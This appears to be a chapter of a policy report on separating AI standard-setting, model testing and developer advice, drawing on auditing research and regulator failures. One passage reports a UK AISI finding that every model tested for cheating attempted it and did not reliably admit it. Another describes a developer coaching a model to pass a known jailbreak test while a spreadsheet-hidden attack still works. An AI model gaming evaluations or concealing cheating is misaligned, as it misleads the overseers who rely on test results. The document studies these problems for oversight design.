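The ban on consultancy may have added some delay, because nervous assessors could treat any conversation with a manufacturer as forbidden advice. In 2022 EU authorities encouraged notified bodies to discuss procedure with manufacturers before and during an assessment, and said that this was not consultancy. A separate body can therefore save some of the time that a combined body does by explaining what it needs without designing the manufacturer's solution.

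### What else differs between them

National delegations have good reason to argue over the wording of a European harmonised standard, because it has legal effects and mistakes in it have serious consequences. UK AISI's blog posts don't have those legal effects, so it can publish a test and correct it within days.

Reaching consensus also takes time, whoever does the testing. Fort expected a small group of like-minded countries to produce standards quickly but with little legitimacy, and a worldwide group to produce them slowly but with more legitimacy. Some of Europe's delay may lead to wider acceptance, although a slow committee can still leave people out.

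The AI Office finished its code of practice less than a year after the AI Act entered into force, while the harmonised standards were still unfinished after two years. Both concern the same law, so comparing them avoids some of the differences between countries. But the code needed no national votes and covers a much narrower range of products. The comparison suggests that procedure strongly affects speed, but it does not show whether the AI Office's other roles helped.

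The tests also differ in depth. CAICT's first benchmark and UK AISI's first results came out a month apart, but CAICT mostly tested what models would say, while UK AISI's tests included hacking and acting autonomously. Even institutes with similar jobs differ in staffing.

Isolating the effect of combining roles would require something closer to an experiment, such as following one body before and after it gained or lost a role while its budget and the kinds of tests it ran stayed the same. None of these bodies has yet provided such a case. The evidence supports the claim that people who test models and write standards in the same organization can pass on lessons sooner, but it isn't enough to estimate how many months that saves.

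### Better scores without better models

Stein and colleagues define an effective audit as one that assesses harms and benefits accurately while keeping cost and delay low. A combined body could produce quick but inaccurate audits, and its clients might not notice for some time.

Suppose the body that wrote the Heron standard also advised Heron's maker on its conversation filter. The maker now knows what the testers count as an attack, how they split it into innocent-looking questions and which filter they think will stop it. It trains the next version on thousands of similar conversations. The failure rate drops from 7 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but an attacker who hides the request inside a spreadsheet succeeds as often as before. Nobody has broken a rule, and the company may sincerely believe that Heron is safer.

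Companies can tune a model to any published test, whoever wrote it. They are more likely to do so when one body holds all three roles, because they learn more from its advice than from its standard. Combining the roles also lets one mistake spread further. If the body's experts have never thought of spreadsheets, they will leave them out of the standard, the test and the advice. With three separate bodies, someone in one of them might think of spreadsheets.

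The US centre's cheating study contains a small example of this benefit. The centre had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's instructions did not state which setting to use, and the centre discovered the difference during the study by reading test records those evaluators had posted. If it had been the only tester, it might have kept comparing models under conditions that let them look up the answers.

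Hidden tests help with some of these problems. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme from July 2026 that tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that handle images as well as text. This stops a model from memorising answers. It does less to prevent coaching, because a company that knows which kinds of question to expect can prepare for them without seeing the test.

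Better testing also doesn't stop models from trying to cheat. In July 2026, months after the American advice appeared, UK AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to CyberScoop, the models did not reliably admit it when asked. A tester that relied on a developer's summary of the results could easily miss the cheating, so companies help more by sharing full test records than by sharing only their models.

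## Why might a body go easy on the firms it tests and advises?

A tester with sound methods and full records can still have a reason to pass a product that should fail. For a commercial laboratory, the simplest reason is money. A small model with invented numbers shows when money is enough to make a laboratory pass such a product.

### When does a false pass pay?

Suppose a private laboratory tests Heron and finds that it fails. The laboratory earns a fee f for the test and a profit a from advising Heron's maker. If it reports the failure, the maker may take its business elsewhere, so the laboratory loses both sums with probability d. If it passes Heron anyway, someone discovers the false pass with probability q, and the laboratory then suffers a loss L from fines, lawsuits and departing customers. A laboratory that cares only about money gains from the false pass when

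d(f + a) > qL

Suppose a laboratory earns $100,000 from testing a firm and $300,000 from advising it. If an honest failing report has a 50% chance of losing the laboratory all of that business, it costs $200,000 on average. If a false pass has a 5% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the laboratory $2 million, the false pass costs $100,000 on average, so it is the more profitable choice. If the laboratory sold no advice, an honest report would cost only $50,000 on average and would be more profitable than a false pass.

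| Situation | Expected cost of an honest fail | Expected cost of a false pass | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells advice, 5% chance of discovery | $200,000 | $100,000 | False pass |
| No advice, 5% chance of discovery | $50,000 | $100,000 | Honest fail |
| No advice, 2% chance of discovery | $50,000 | $40,000 | False pass |
| Sells advice, 15% chance of discovery | $200,000 | $300,000 | Honest fail |

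With the original numbers, the laboratory gains from a false pass once the profit from advice exceeds $100,000. Banning advice does not guarantee honesty, because the fee alone can tempt the laboratory when discovery is unlikely enough. Frequent checks can keep a laboratory honest even if it sells advice. A third remedy is to reduce d. If the maker could neither choose nor dismiss its tester, d would be close to zero and the laboratory would have nothing to gain from a false pass.

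In the model, the laboratory has already done the testing. But a laboratory can also save money by testing less thoroughly, and then it has no failure to hide. The auditor of PIP's breast implants, for example, never had an implant tested.

### Access instead of fees

UK AISI and the US centre risk losing access to the next model, not fees. In the formula, the value of that access, v, replaces f + a, so a body gains from leniency when dv is greater than qL. If d is still 0.5 and q is 0.05, it gains unless the loss from discovery, L, is more than ten times v.

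It is hard to put a money value on an institute's access to firms, or on what it could lose by going easy on them. Access makes its research possible, makes it useful to ministers and accounts for much of its appeal to recruits. But an institute might not survive the news that one of its reports had played down a danger that later killed people. That loss could easily be more than ten times the value of access, although the staff who wrote the report may have left by then.

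The chance of losing access may also be lower than 0.5, because a company that shut out a government institute after a bad report would look as if it had something to hide. UK AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra was unflattering. If OpenAI still gives the institute its next major model on similar terms, that will be some evidence that the chance is lower.

On the other hand, an institute that issues no certificates can still be lenient. It can skip a test, soften a sentence in a report or tell only the company about a weakness. Outsiders are less likely to discover any of these than a false certificate, so q is lower too.

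### Loyalty, pride and checking one's own work

Much leniency is probably less deliberate than knowingly hiding the truth. *The Impact of Auditor-Provided Non-Audit Services on Audit Quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023) describes two such dangers for accountants who also act as consultants. One is self-review, in which auditors have to judge work that follows from their own advice. The other is familiarity, in which auditors who work closely with a client's managers become too sympathetic to be properly sceptical.

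Heron's testers face both, and they may believe that their filter works. A larger fine would not help much, because people who believe they are giving an honest pass do not expect to be punished for it. Involving a colleague who had no part in the advice would help more.

Professional pride can discourage this leniency. Many testers would hate to miss a dangerous weakness, whatever their employer stood to earn. Lisic, Myers and colleagues (2019), in *Do Accounting Firm Consulting Revenues Affect Audit Quality?*, summarise a theory by Fischer and Huddart in which strong professional norms protect audit quality even in firms that sell consulting, unless the rewards for pleasing consulting clients outweigh those norms.

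The model also treats the relationship as a single sale. According to the economist Linda DeAngelo, whose theory Quick and colleagues explain, auditors often charge less than cost in the first year, when they are still learning how a client works. They recover the money in later years, so a client who threatens to leave puts several years of profit at risk. Advising the client can strengthen this tie even if it earns nothing, because what the auditors learn makes the next audit cheaper to carry out. That knowledge can also make the audit better, so we can't tell from theory alone whether advice does more harm than good.

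### Two theories about splitting the work

In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) give a formal argument for dividing a regulator's work. They assume that regulators are self-interested and might make a secret deal with the firm they oversee. Splitting the tasks and the means of monitoring the firm leaves each regulator with less discretion to abuse. Competition between regulators then makes it easier to design rules that remove the incentive for secret deals. Splitting the work in advance also commits the government against capture, which it may find hard to resist later.

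For example, if one laboratory tested Heron for both hacking and biological weapons, Heron's maker could get a clean report by making a deal with that laboratory alone. If two laboratories did the testing and each held its own results, a deal with one would leave the other free to report a danger.

The result depends on the regulators offering deals that the firm would accept whatever its hidden characteristics, such as its true costs. Laffont and Martimort also discuss how separation affects economic efficiency and who receives the profits. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) uses a related model and finds that having two regulators reduces the extra profit the firm makes from knowing more than they do, but also makes the outcome less efficient. A rough AI equivalent of this inefficiency would be two testers whose separate demands delay a useful and safe model.

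This argument supports having two testers more clearly than it supports separating standards, testing and advice, because a standards writer who never sees test results cannot expose a lenient tester. Splitting the roles helps most if each body gets enough information to notice when another has gone wrong.

A second theory explains leniency without secret deals. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a worker with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Strong rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the others. In a body that tests and advises, managers can count the companies it has helped, the weaknesses those companies have fixed and the days this took, but not the dangers its tests missed. Honest staff with too little time may therefore spend more of it on advice and test less thoroughly, without meaning to favour any company.

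One remedy is to give easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. Another is to reward staff less for the easily measured work, which would let a single body keep the shared expertise its defenders value.

### The Gujarat experiment

Economists have tested some of these ideas on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in its water and air, and recommends ways to control them.

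The state regulator distrusted the audit reports and barely reviewed them, although the rules looked strict. An audit team could take on no more than 15 plants a year, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

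Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for two years. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned about half of them at random to new rules:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
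- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges check a sample of those plants as well.

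Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

The new rules reduced such false readings by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new rules still reported suspiciously many particle readings just below the limit.

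Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations below that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Part of the difference also came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and the estimated effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

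In the model's terms, the new rules cut d by no longer letting the plant choose its auditor, and raised q by repeating the readings. Because Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, nobody can say how much each one achieved. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The changes also reinforce one another, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no checks could collect the money without visiting the plant.

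Recommending pollution controls was still part of the auditors' job under the new rules, and they became much more accurate. This suggests that a body can test and advise the same firm without making the test inaccurate. However, these recommendations came with the audit rather than as a separate, more profitable service that a plant could threaten to stop buying.

### Rating agencies that also sell advice

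Credit rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its debts, and the company usually pays for the rating. The agencies or their subsidiaries sometimes also sell the company risk consulting, or an opinion on how a planned merger would affect its rating.

Since 2010, Indian rating agencies have had to disclose which of the companies they rate also buy other services from them. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, used these disclosures to study 7,083 companies between 2010 and 2015, of which 473 bought such services. They compared the ratings that different agencies gave the same company in the same year, because buyers tended to be larger and more profitable than other companies, which would have made a direct comparison of the two groups misleading.

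A credit rating agency that sold a company other services rated it about 0.3 steps higher, on a 20-step scale, than agencies that did not. The more the company paid, the higher the rating. The gap grew to about one step where agencies disagreed about a company and at least one rated it just below an important threshold, such as the lowest grade that certain investors may buy. Baghai and Becker advise caution about the larger figure because they selected these companies partly by their ratings.

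A higher rating could be correct if the agency learned something reassuring while advising the company, or if its advice made the company safer. In either case, clients that bought advice should default no more often than other companies with the same rating. But they defaulted more often, by about one percentage point a year when the average default rate was 3.8 per cent, which suggests the agencies rated them too generously.

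The data cannot show whether the agencies knowingly favoured their clients. Companies may also have learned from the consultants how to look safer than they were. That would resemble the coaching problem with Heron, and a rule against bribes would not prevent it.

The bias appeared even though the Indian agencies kept their consulting in specialised subsidiaries behind internal barriers. This is a reason to worry about the EU AI Act's ban on consultancy, which does not name a notified body's sister companies.

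Rating agencies also illustrate self-review. In 2001 Robin Monro-Davies, then chief executive of the agency Fitch, explained why Fitch had hesitated to sell advance opinions on ratings. If an agency promises a company the top grade, he said, "it becomes more difficult to change your mind afterwards". An AI tester that tells a developer a planned safeguard will be good enough would likewise find it harder to reach a different conclusion later.

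### Accountants before and after Sarbanes-Oxley

There is much more research on accountants, but its findings are less clear. In the 1980s and 1990s, big American accounting firms earned a great deal from consulting, much of it for companies whose accounts they audited. Critics said the firms sold audits cheaply to win consulting work. After several accounting scandals, including the collapse of Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audited.

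Lisic and colleagues examined 46,864 annual accounts from 2000 to 2013. They counted an audit as poor if the company later had to correct the accounts. Before the Act, poor audits were more common at accounting firms that earned a larger share of their revenue from consulting. Investors also reacted less to surprising profits at companies audited by those firms, as if they trusted the figures less. After the Act, when firms earned most of their consulting revenue from companies they did not audit, the researchers found no significant effect on audit quality or investors' reactions.

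Any improvement in audits after the Act may not be due to the ban, because the Act also created a new body to inspect auditors, which could have improved audits on its own. The data also begin only two years before the Act. Even after 2002, errors were more likely at companies that bought more of the advisory services their auditor was still allowed to sell them. Selling advice to the company being tested therefore seems to matter more than having a large consulting business.

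Other researchers disagree. Koh, Rajgopal and Srinivasan (2013), in *Non-audit services and financial reporting quality*, used data from 1978 to 1980. According to Lisic and colleagues, they found better accounts where clients paid their auditors more for other services. Quick and colleagues reviewed 124 studies published between 1985 and 2022. The studies do not clearly show that other services make audits worse, but most of those on perceptions show that investors and others trust an audit less when the auditor also provides other services. Tax advice looks less harmful than other consulting, and several studies linked it to better accounts.

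Some of these studies looked at whether auditors warned that a struggling company might not survive. Of the 19 that Quick and colleagues list, ten found that selling the company other services made no difference to these warnings, four found fewer warnings and five had mixed results.

These results are less reassuring than they look, because researchers rarely know which companies deserved a warning. An auditor might rightly omit a warning because its advice rescued the company, or wrongly omit one to please the company, and the two cases look the same in the data unless the company fails. Finding no effect may therefore mean that advice is harmless, that its benefits and harms cancel out, or that the measure is too crude.

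*Auditor-Provided Non-Audit Services and Audit Effectiveness and Efficiency* (2012) found that before 2002, audits finished sooner when clients paid more for other services, and that this advantage faded after the Act. Auditors who already knew the client may have worked more efficiently. But Quick and colleagues point out that an audit can also finish quickly because the auditor and the managers had few arguments.

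The pressure to sell advice may return when testing pays badly. Mendoza College of Business' *Shifting Fees and Increasing Restatements* (2018) reports research by Erik Beardsley suggesting that some accounting firms had turned back to other services, partly because audits had become less profitable. A private AI tester that wins work by charging little for evaluations could face the same pressure.

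### How would anyone find out?

Researchers in each of these fields could eventually check the tester's verdict against more accurate evidence, but whether they can do so in AI depends on what the tester said.

| Verdict | What can prove it wrong | When |
|---|---|---|
| A plant's pollution is within the limit | A second reading | Within days or weeks |
| A company is likely to repay its debts | A default | Often within a year |
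| A company's accounts are accurate | A later correction | Sometimes years later |
| A model's safeguards hold | Users who get past them | Possibly within days of release |
| A model cannot help build a weapon | A better test, or an attack | Possibly never |

A tester that makes a false claim about Heron's safeguards risks being caught, because thousands of users will try to get past them. It takes much less risk if it falsely claims that Heron lacks the knowledge to help build a weapon, because the first person to disprove that may be a criminal with no reason to publish. The chance of discovery is therefore likely to be lowest for some of the worst dangers, and in the model a low chance of discovery can make a false pass worthwhile even for a tester that sells no advice.

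Repeating a test is in one way easier for AI than for pollution, because a developer can give a second tester exactly the same version of a model, while a factory's waste changes from day to day. If two testers got very different results from automated tests with fixed settings, that would be suspicious. Such differences would not be suspicious in open-ended attacks by experts, since one team may be more skilled or have more time and computing power, but a lenient tester could use the same explanation as an excuse for finding fewer problems. Adapting the Gujarat reforms to AI therefore takes more than having a second tester repeat the work.

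The financial evidence applies best to private testers that a developer chooses and pays, including the outside safety auditors that six AI makers have agreed to hire. If these auditors also sell the makers advice, they will closely resemble the Indian rating agencies. The effect might be quite different in size, because there are far fewer AI makers than borrowers and losing one would hurt an auditor more. EU notified bodies are closer to Gujarat's auditors, because the maker usually chooses and pays them but is not allowed to buy consultancy from them. CAICT could resemble either, depending on what it charges and whether it sells help to individual companies.

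None of these studies looked at a public institute that charges no fees and depends on firms' goodwill for access. Self-review is the problem most likely to affect UK AISI and the US centre, because it doesn't depend on payment. The effect of wanting access is harder to predict. A comparison like Baghai and Becker's would help if two testers, only one of which had advised the developer, examined the same version of a model and both published their findings.

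## What happened when public agencies both promoted and policed an industry?

A dual mandate to promote and police an industry can give a public agency a reason to be lenient, even though it does not depend on fees from satisfied clients as a private auditor does. After a disaster, governments often blame the mandate and split the agency. The United States divided its nuclear regulator in 1974 and its offshore drilling regulator after an oil spill in 2010. After the Fukushima meltdown of 2011, Japan reorganised its nuclear regulator, which had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Carrigan (2012) compares these reforms in *Structured to Fail?* and doubts that such splits always fix what went wrong.

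### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build nuclear power stations. It required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also made the country's nuclear weapons, both to encourage this new industry and to license its reactors.

The regulators were the weaker half of the AEC. They depended for safety research on the reactor development division, which cared more about designing new reactors than about doubts over the safety of existing ones. The AEC's wish to promote the industry also affected what the public learned. In 1965, scientists working for the AEC found that a severe accident could do much more damage than a 1957 study had estimated, partly because reactors had become larger. The AEC did not release their work until 1973.

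The AEC was broken up after it lost public trust, rather than after a disaster at a commercial plant. It lost that trust in a dispute over the emergency systems that flood an overheating reactor with water. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, the water didn't reach the mock reactor core as it was supposed to. The AEC issued interim rules and kept licensing plants. At public hearings that began in 1972, several of its own experts testified that they doubted the rules were strict enough.

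Carrigan describes years of mounting complaints that the AEC's safety programmes could not prevent a disaster. Congress responded with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which assigned safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and nuclear power development to a separate agency.

In March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny found that a valve had stuck open and that the operators, misreading their instruments, had cut back the emergency cooling. Operators at an Ohio plant had made the same mistake with a stuck valve in 1977, but nobody had made sure that operators elsewhere learned from it. The commission also found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, which had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, even though Congress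 had changed their legal duty.

A duty to promote an industry can also return. In May 2025 an executive order told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power as well as safety.

### The Minerals Management Service

The US interior secretary, James Watt, created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982 because responsibility for offshore oil had been too divided. One bureau of the Interior Department sold the leases, while another supervised the drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue. The two quarrelled over who was responsible for what. An independent commission found that the government was losing several hundred million dollars a year, partly because companies were taking oil without reporting it. Watt gave the MMS the job of leasing offshore tracts, policing safety and collecting the money.

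The agency's revenue and safety staff seldom worked together. In 2008, more than half of its accounting and budget staff were based in Colorado and hardly any in Louisiana, where 69 per cent of its engineers and investigators worked. When oil companies corrected their production figures, the offshore staff did not tell the people who checked the payments. Leasing and safety staff, however, belonged to the same division and often used the same studies.

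Some inspectors were also close to the companies. The department's inspector general found that staff in the Lake Charles office in Louisiana had accepted meals, sports tickets and hunting trips from offshore operators, a practice that ended in 2007. One employee said that "almost all of our inspectors have worked for oil companies". A former MMS director, Elizabeth Birnbaum, told investigators that no school taught the necessary skills. The agency therefore hired people who had worked on the rigs and still had friends there.

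On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and millions of barrels of oil escaped from the well. President Obama's national commission primarily blamed the companies, concluding that better management by BP, Halliburton and Transocean "would almost certainly have prevented the blowout", as quoted by McCoy (2011) in *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause*.

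The commission also blamed the government. Its co-chairman, Bob Graham, said regulators were "consistently outmatched" and the department lacked the expertise to enforce its rules (KUNC, 2011). He also blamed the agency's mixed duties, which had led to "revenue trumping safety", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

The department had announced the break-up of MMS within a month of the explosion. A new revenue office opened in October 2010. A year later the department put leasing and safety into separate bureaus. The commission wanted a safety agency that was more independent than that and could pay enough to attract first-rate technical staff.

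### Did the break-up address the cause?

Carrigan accepts that MMS may have been too lenient but thinks critics misjudged the reason. He argues that if collecting revenue had corrupted safety work, the revenue side should have done well at the expense of the safety side, but Congress kept criticising revenue collection and gave it more money to improve. Revenue staff grew from 466 to 691 between 1983 and 1997, while the offshore division shrank from almost 1,100 people to 853. Spending on safety regulation fell by 24 per cent after inflation.

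Critics also pointed out that from the 1990s MMS could keep some of the rent companies paid for their leases. But Congress fixed the amount in advance, and the rent came from leases not yet producing oil, so approving more drilling would not have brought the agency more money.

Carrigan argues that leasing and safety conflicted, but that Congress, presidents and voters decided which came first. MMS staff testified to Congress 35 times outside budget hearings between 1998 and 2009, and none of those hearings dealt with the agency's safety regulation. A 2006 law ordered the agency to offer more than eight million acres of the Gulf for lease. By early 2010, more Americans gave priority to economic growth than to protecting the environment, for the first time since Gallup began asking in 1984. A separate safety agency would have faced the same pressure, and splitting the work between agencies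 risked bringing back the quarrels of the years before 1982.

His case is stronger on revenue than on leasing. As he partly concedes, budgets and office locations reveal little about the choices of the few senior officials who oversaw everything. Political pressure also works through an agency's structure. When one director is responsible for both lease sales and safety, pressure for more sales also falls on the people who might object to them. Some MMS scientists did complain that leasing decisions gave too little weight to their warnings. A separate safety bureau might still have given way, but it would have had less reason to keep its objections private.

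The department has since reversed half of the split. In July 2026 it merged the leasing and safety bureaus into the Marine Minerals Administration and left revenue collection separate. The order, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, cites duplicated management and computer systems and the administration's goal of "energy dominance". It also argues that reviews of the 2010 disaster mainly blamed the companies, not MMS's structure. That is true of the immediate causes, but catching companies' mistakes is a safety regulator's job, and the same national commission put a separate safety agency at the top of its recommendations.

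Carrigan's evidence suggests that the department has kept the less important separation and reunited the two jobs that conflicted more, although those jobs also needed more coordination.

Stevenson's *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (2026) reports that people who had investigated regulation before the spill warned that the merger could weaken oversight. Democratic lawmakers asked Congress's auditors to examine the merger and questioned its timing, because the administration wanted to cut the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20 per cent (E&E News, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). If safety inspections get worse, it will be hard to tell whether the merger or the staff cuts caused it.

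*Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* (Patteson, 2026) reports that the new agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, was due to leave in September for Halliburton, one of the three companies the commission had blamed. Officials who think they may want jobs in the industry they regulate have a conflict of interest however the government arranges its agencies.

### The FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

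The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 made what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responsible for both promoting civil aviation and keeping it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Accident investigators blamed a maintenance contractor that had mishandled oxygen generators, the airline that should have supervised it, and the FAA, which had not required smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold. That October, Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote air commerce and made safety its highest priority. The reform was narrower than the AEC's, because the FAA remained one agency with the same staff and still had a legal duty to encourage the development of civil aeronautics.

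The FAA has long let private engineers check designs on its behalf, because it cannot afford enough specialists to examine every part of every aircraft. From 2009 Boeing did this work through an internal unit. By the late 2010s the unit had about 1,500 employees, and fewer than 50 people at the FAA oversaw them.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing let it move the tail about four times as far as first planned, but the FAA staff who decided what pilots had to learn did not know this. Boeing had a strong reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training.

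Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, and 346 people died.

In its September 2020 findings, the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of respondents in that role reported undue pressure.

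Delegation explains only part of what the FAA did. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA warned pilots and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists on other safety questions after Boeing objected.

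Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each Boeing employee who acts for it, and Boeing's managers may not interfere with their work. Boeing's manufacturing problems continued despite these rules. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it. Accident investigators again criticised both Boeing and the FAA's oversight.

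### A dual mandate among other causes

| Agency and failure | Legal duty to promote the industry at the time? | Shortage of staff, money or knowledge | Who did the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, reactor cooling, early 1970s | Yes | Regulators relied on the promotional side for research | AEC staff |
| NRC, Three Mile Island, 1979 | No | Lessons from an earlier incident did not reach other plants | NRC staff |
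| MMS, Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Yes, through leasing | Too little expertise in deep-water drilling | MMS staff, with standards developed partly by industry |
| FAA, 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Largely removed in 1996 | Fewer than 50 overseers for about 1,500 Boeing staff | Mostly Boeing employees acting for the FAA |

Two of these failures came after Congress had removed or greatly reduced the regulator's duty to promote the industry, so removing that duty is not enough to make a regulator effective. In every case the regulator lacked knowledge it needed, and separating the roles would not have supplied it. Delegation created another conflict of interest at the FAA, because Boeing paid the people who checked its work.

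We cannot tell from four failures how often a dual mandate does harm, because official inquiries seldom examine agencies where nothing has gone wrong. Carrigan therefore also compared 144 federal agencies. Between 2002 and 2008, the White House budget office scored nearly every government programme from 0 to 100 on how well it achieved its goals. Carrigan averaged the scores of 1,062 programmes by agency, giving more weight to programmes with larger budgets.

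| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and does other work | 38 | 47.9 |

The agencies with mixed duties still scored about 9.5 points lower after Carrigan adjusted for their funding and either their political leaning or their parent department. Most other combinations of work, such as making grants and doing research, had no clear effect on the scores.

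Mixed agencies did about equally badly at regulation and at their other work, with average scores of 49.0 and 48.2. If other work crowded out policing, as the common explanation holds, they should have done worse at regulation. Part of the problem seems to be confusion about priorities. About 29 per cent of staff in mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32 per cent in the others. Carrigan also suspects that mixed agencies often have work that is harder to coordinate, which would lower their scores even if their staff understood the goals perfectly.

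The scores are a rough guide. They came from President George W. Bush's budget office, which rated conservative agencies more highly. A difference in political leaning as large as that between the Labor and Interior departments was worth about 11 points, more than the effect of mixing duties. The scores also measured success against stated goals, so a lenient regulator with easy goals could have scored well. "Other work" included many activities besides promoting the regulated industry.

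Carrigan's later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), comes closer to studying a true dual mandate. It found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to both support and restrain the same people or companies. Staff were less sure of their agency's priorities when it had to do both. Among the AI bodies, the EU AI Office fits this description best, because it helps AI companies innovate and can also fine them. The finding applies less directly to the US centre, which has only part of a dual mandate.

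This does not make separation the right choice in every case. In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), the book version of the research, Carrigan argues that keeping competing missions in one agency can be better than dividing them. The history of offshore oil before 1982 supports him, since two specialised bureaus lost both money and control.

### Why NHTSA can write standards and run tests

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes car standards and tests cars against them, but it has no duty to promote car sales. It also does not approve new models. Under a 1966 law, makers certify that their own cars meet the standards, and NHTSA then buys some of those cars from dealers and tests them. If a car fails, the maker's claim was false, and NHTSA has no approval of its own to defend. The FAA, by contrast, had approved the 737 MAX, so grounding it meant admitting its own mistake.

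Self-certification works only if makers expect punishment for false claims. NHTSA can investigate a suspected defect, order a recall and seek fines. AI companies also largely police themselves, but they face no similar threat of punishment from the US centre. In September 2026 President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them, ABC News reported.

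NHTSA also gives advice, but much of it is public, which makes it very different from privately helping one company pass a test. When a manufacturer asks what a standard means, the agency's lawyers can publish their answer in a letter, so competitors get the same explanation and critics can object to it.

NHTSA also rates cars for buyers. It has published crash-test results by model since 1979 and has used star ratings since the 1990s. Carmakers advertise good ratings, as CAICT's clients advertise their certificates, but buyers can also look up the bad ones. As cars improved, most models earned four or five stars and the ratings became less useful, so NHTSA made the tests harder for 2011 models.

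Outsiders can check the agency's work because anyone can buy the same car. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a laboratory funded by insurers, began testing crashes in which only the front corner of a car hits an obstacle. Of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury models it tested, only three were rated good or acceptable. Makers had designed their cars around the established tests, and a second tester exposed the weakness by using a different one. Outside laboratories can similarly run their own tests on AI models after release.

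NHTSA has had serious failures of its own. For about a decade General Motors sold cars with ignition switches that could slip out of position, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. In 2007 an NHTSA official proposed investigating the airbags, but the agency decided not to. In 2015 the transport department's inspector general blamed poor analysis of accident data and inadequate staff training.

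## Are the American and British institutes independent of industry and government?

Neither the US centre nor UK AISI charges the companies whose models it tests, so neither depends on them for income. But both recruit from those companies and belong to governments that want their AI industries to grow. In 2026 the American government replaced the centre's director within days of his arrival and reportedly limited what the centre could publish. Nobody has reported anything comparable in Britain, where the main concern is how many results UK AISI keeps private.

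### Two directors in three months

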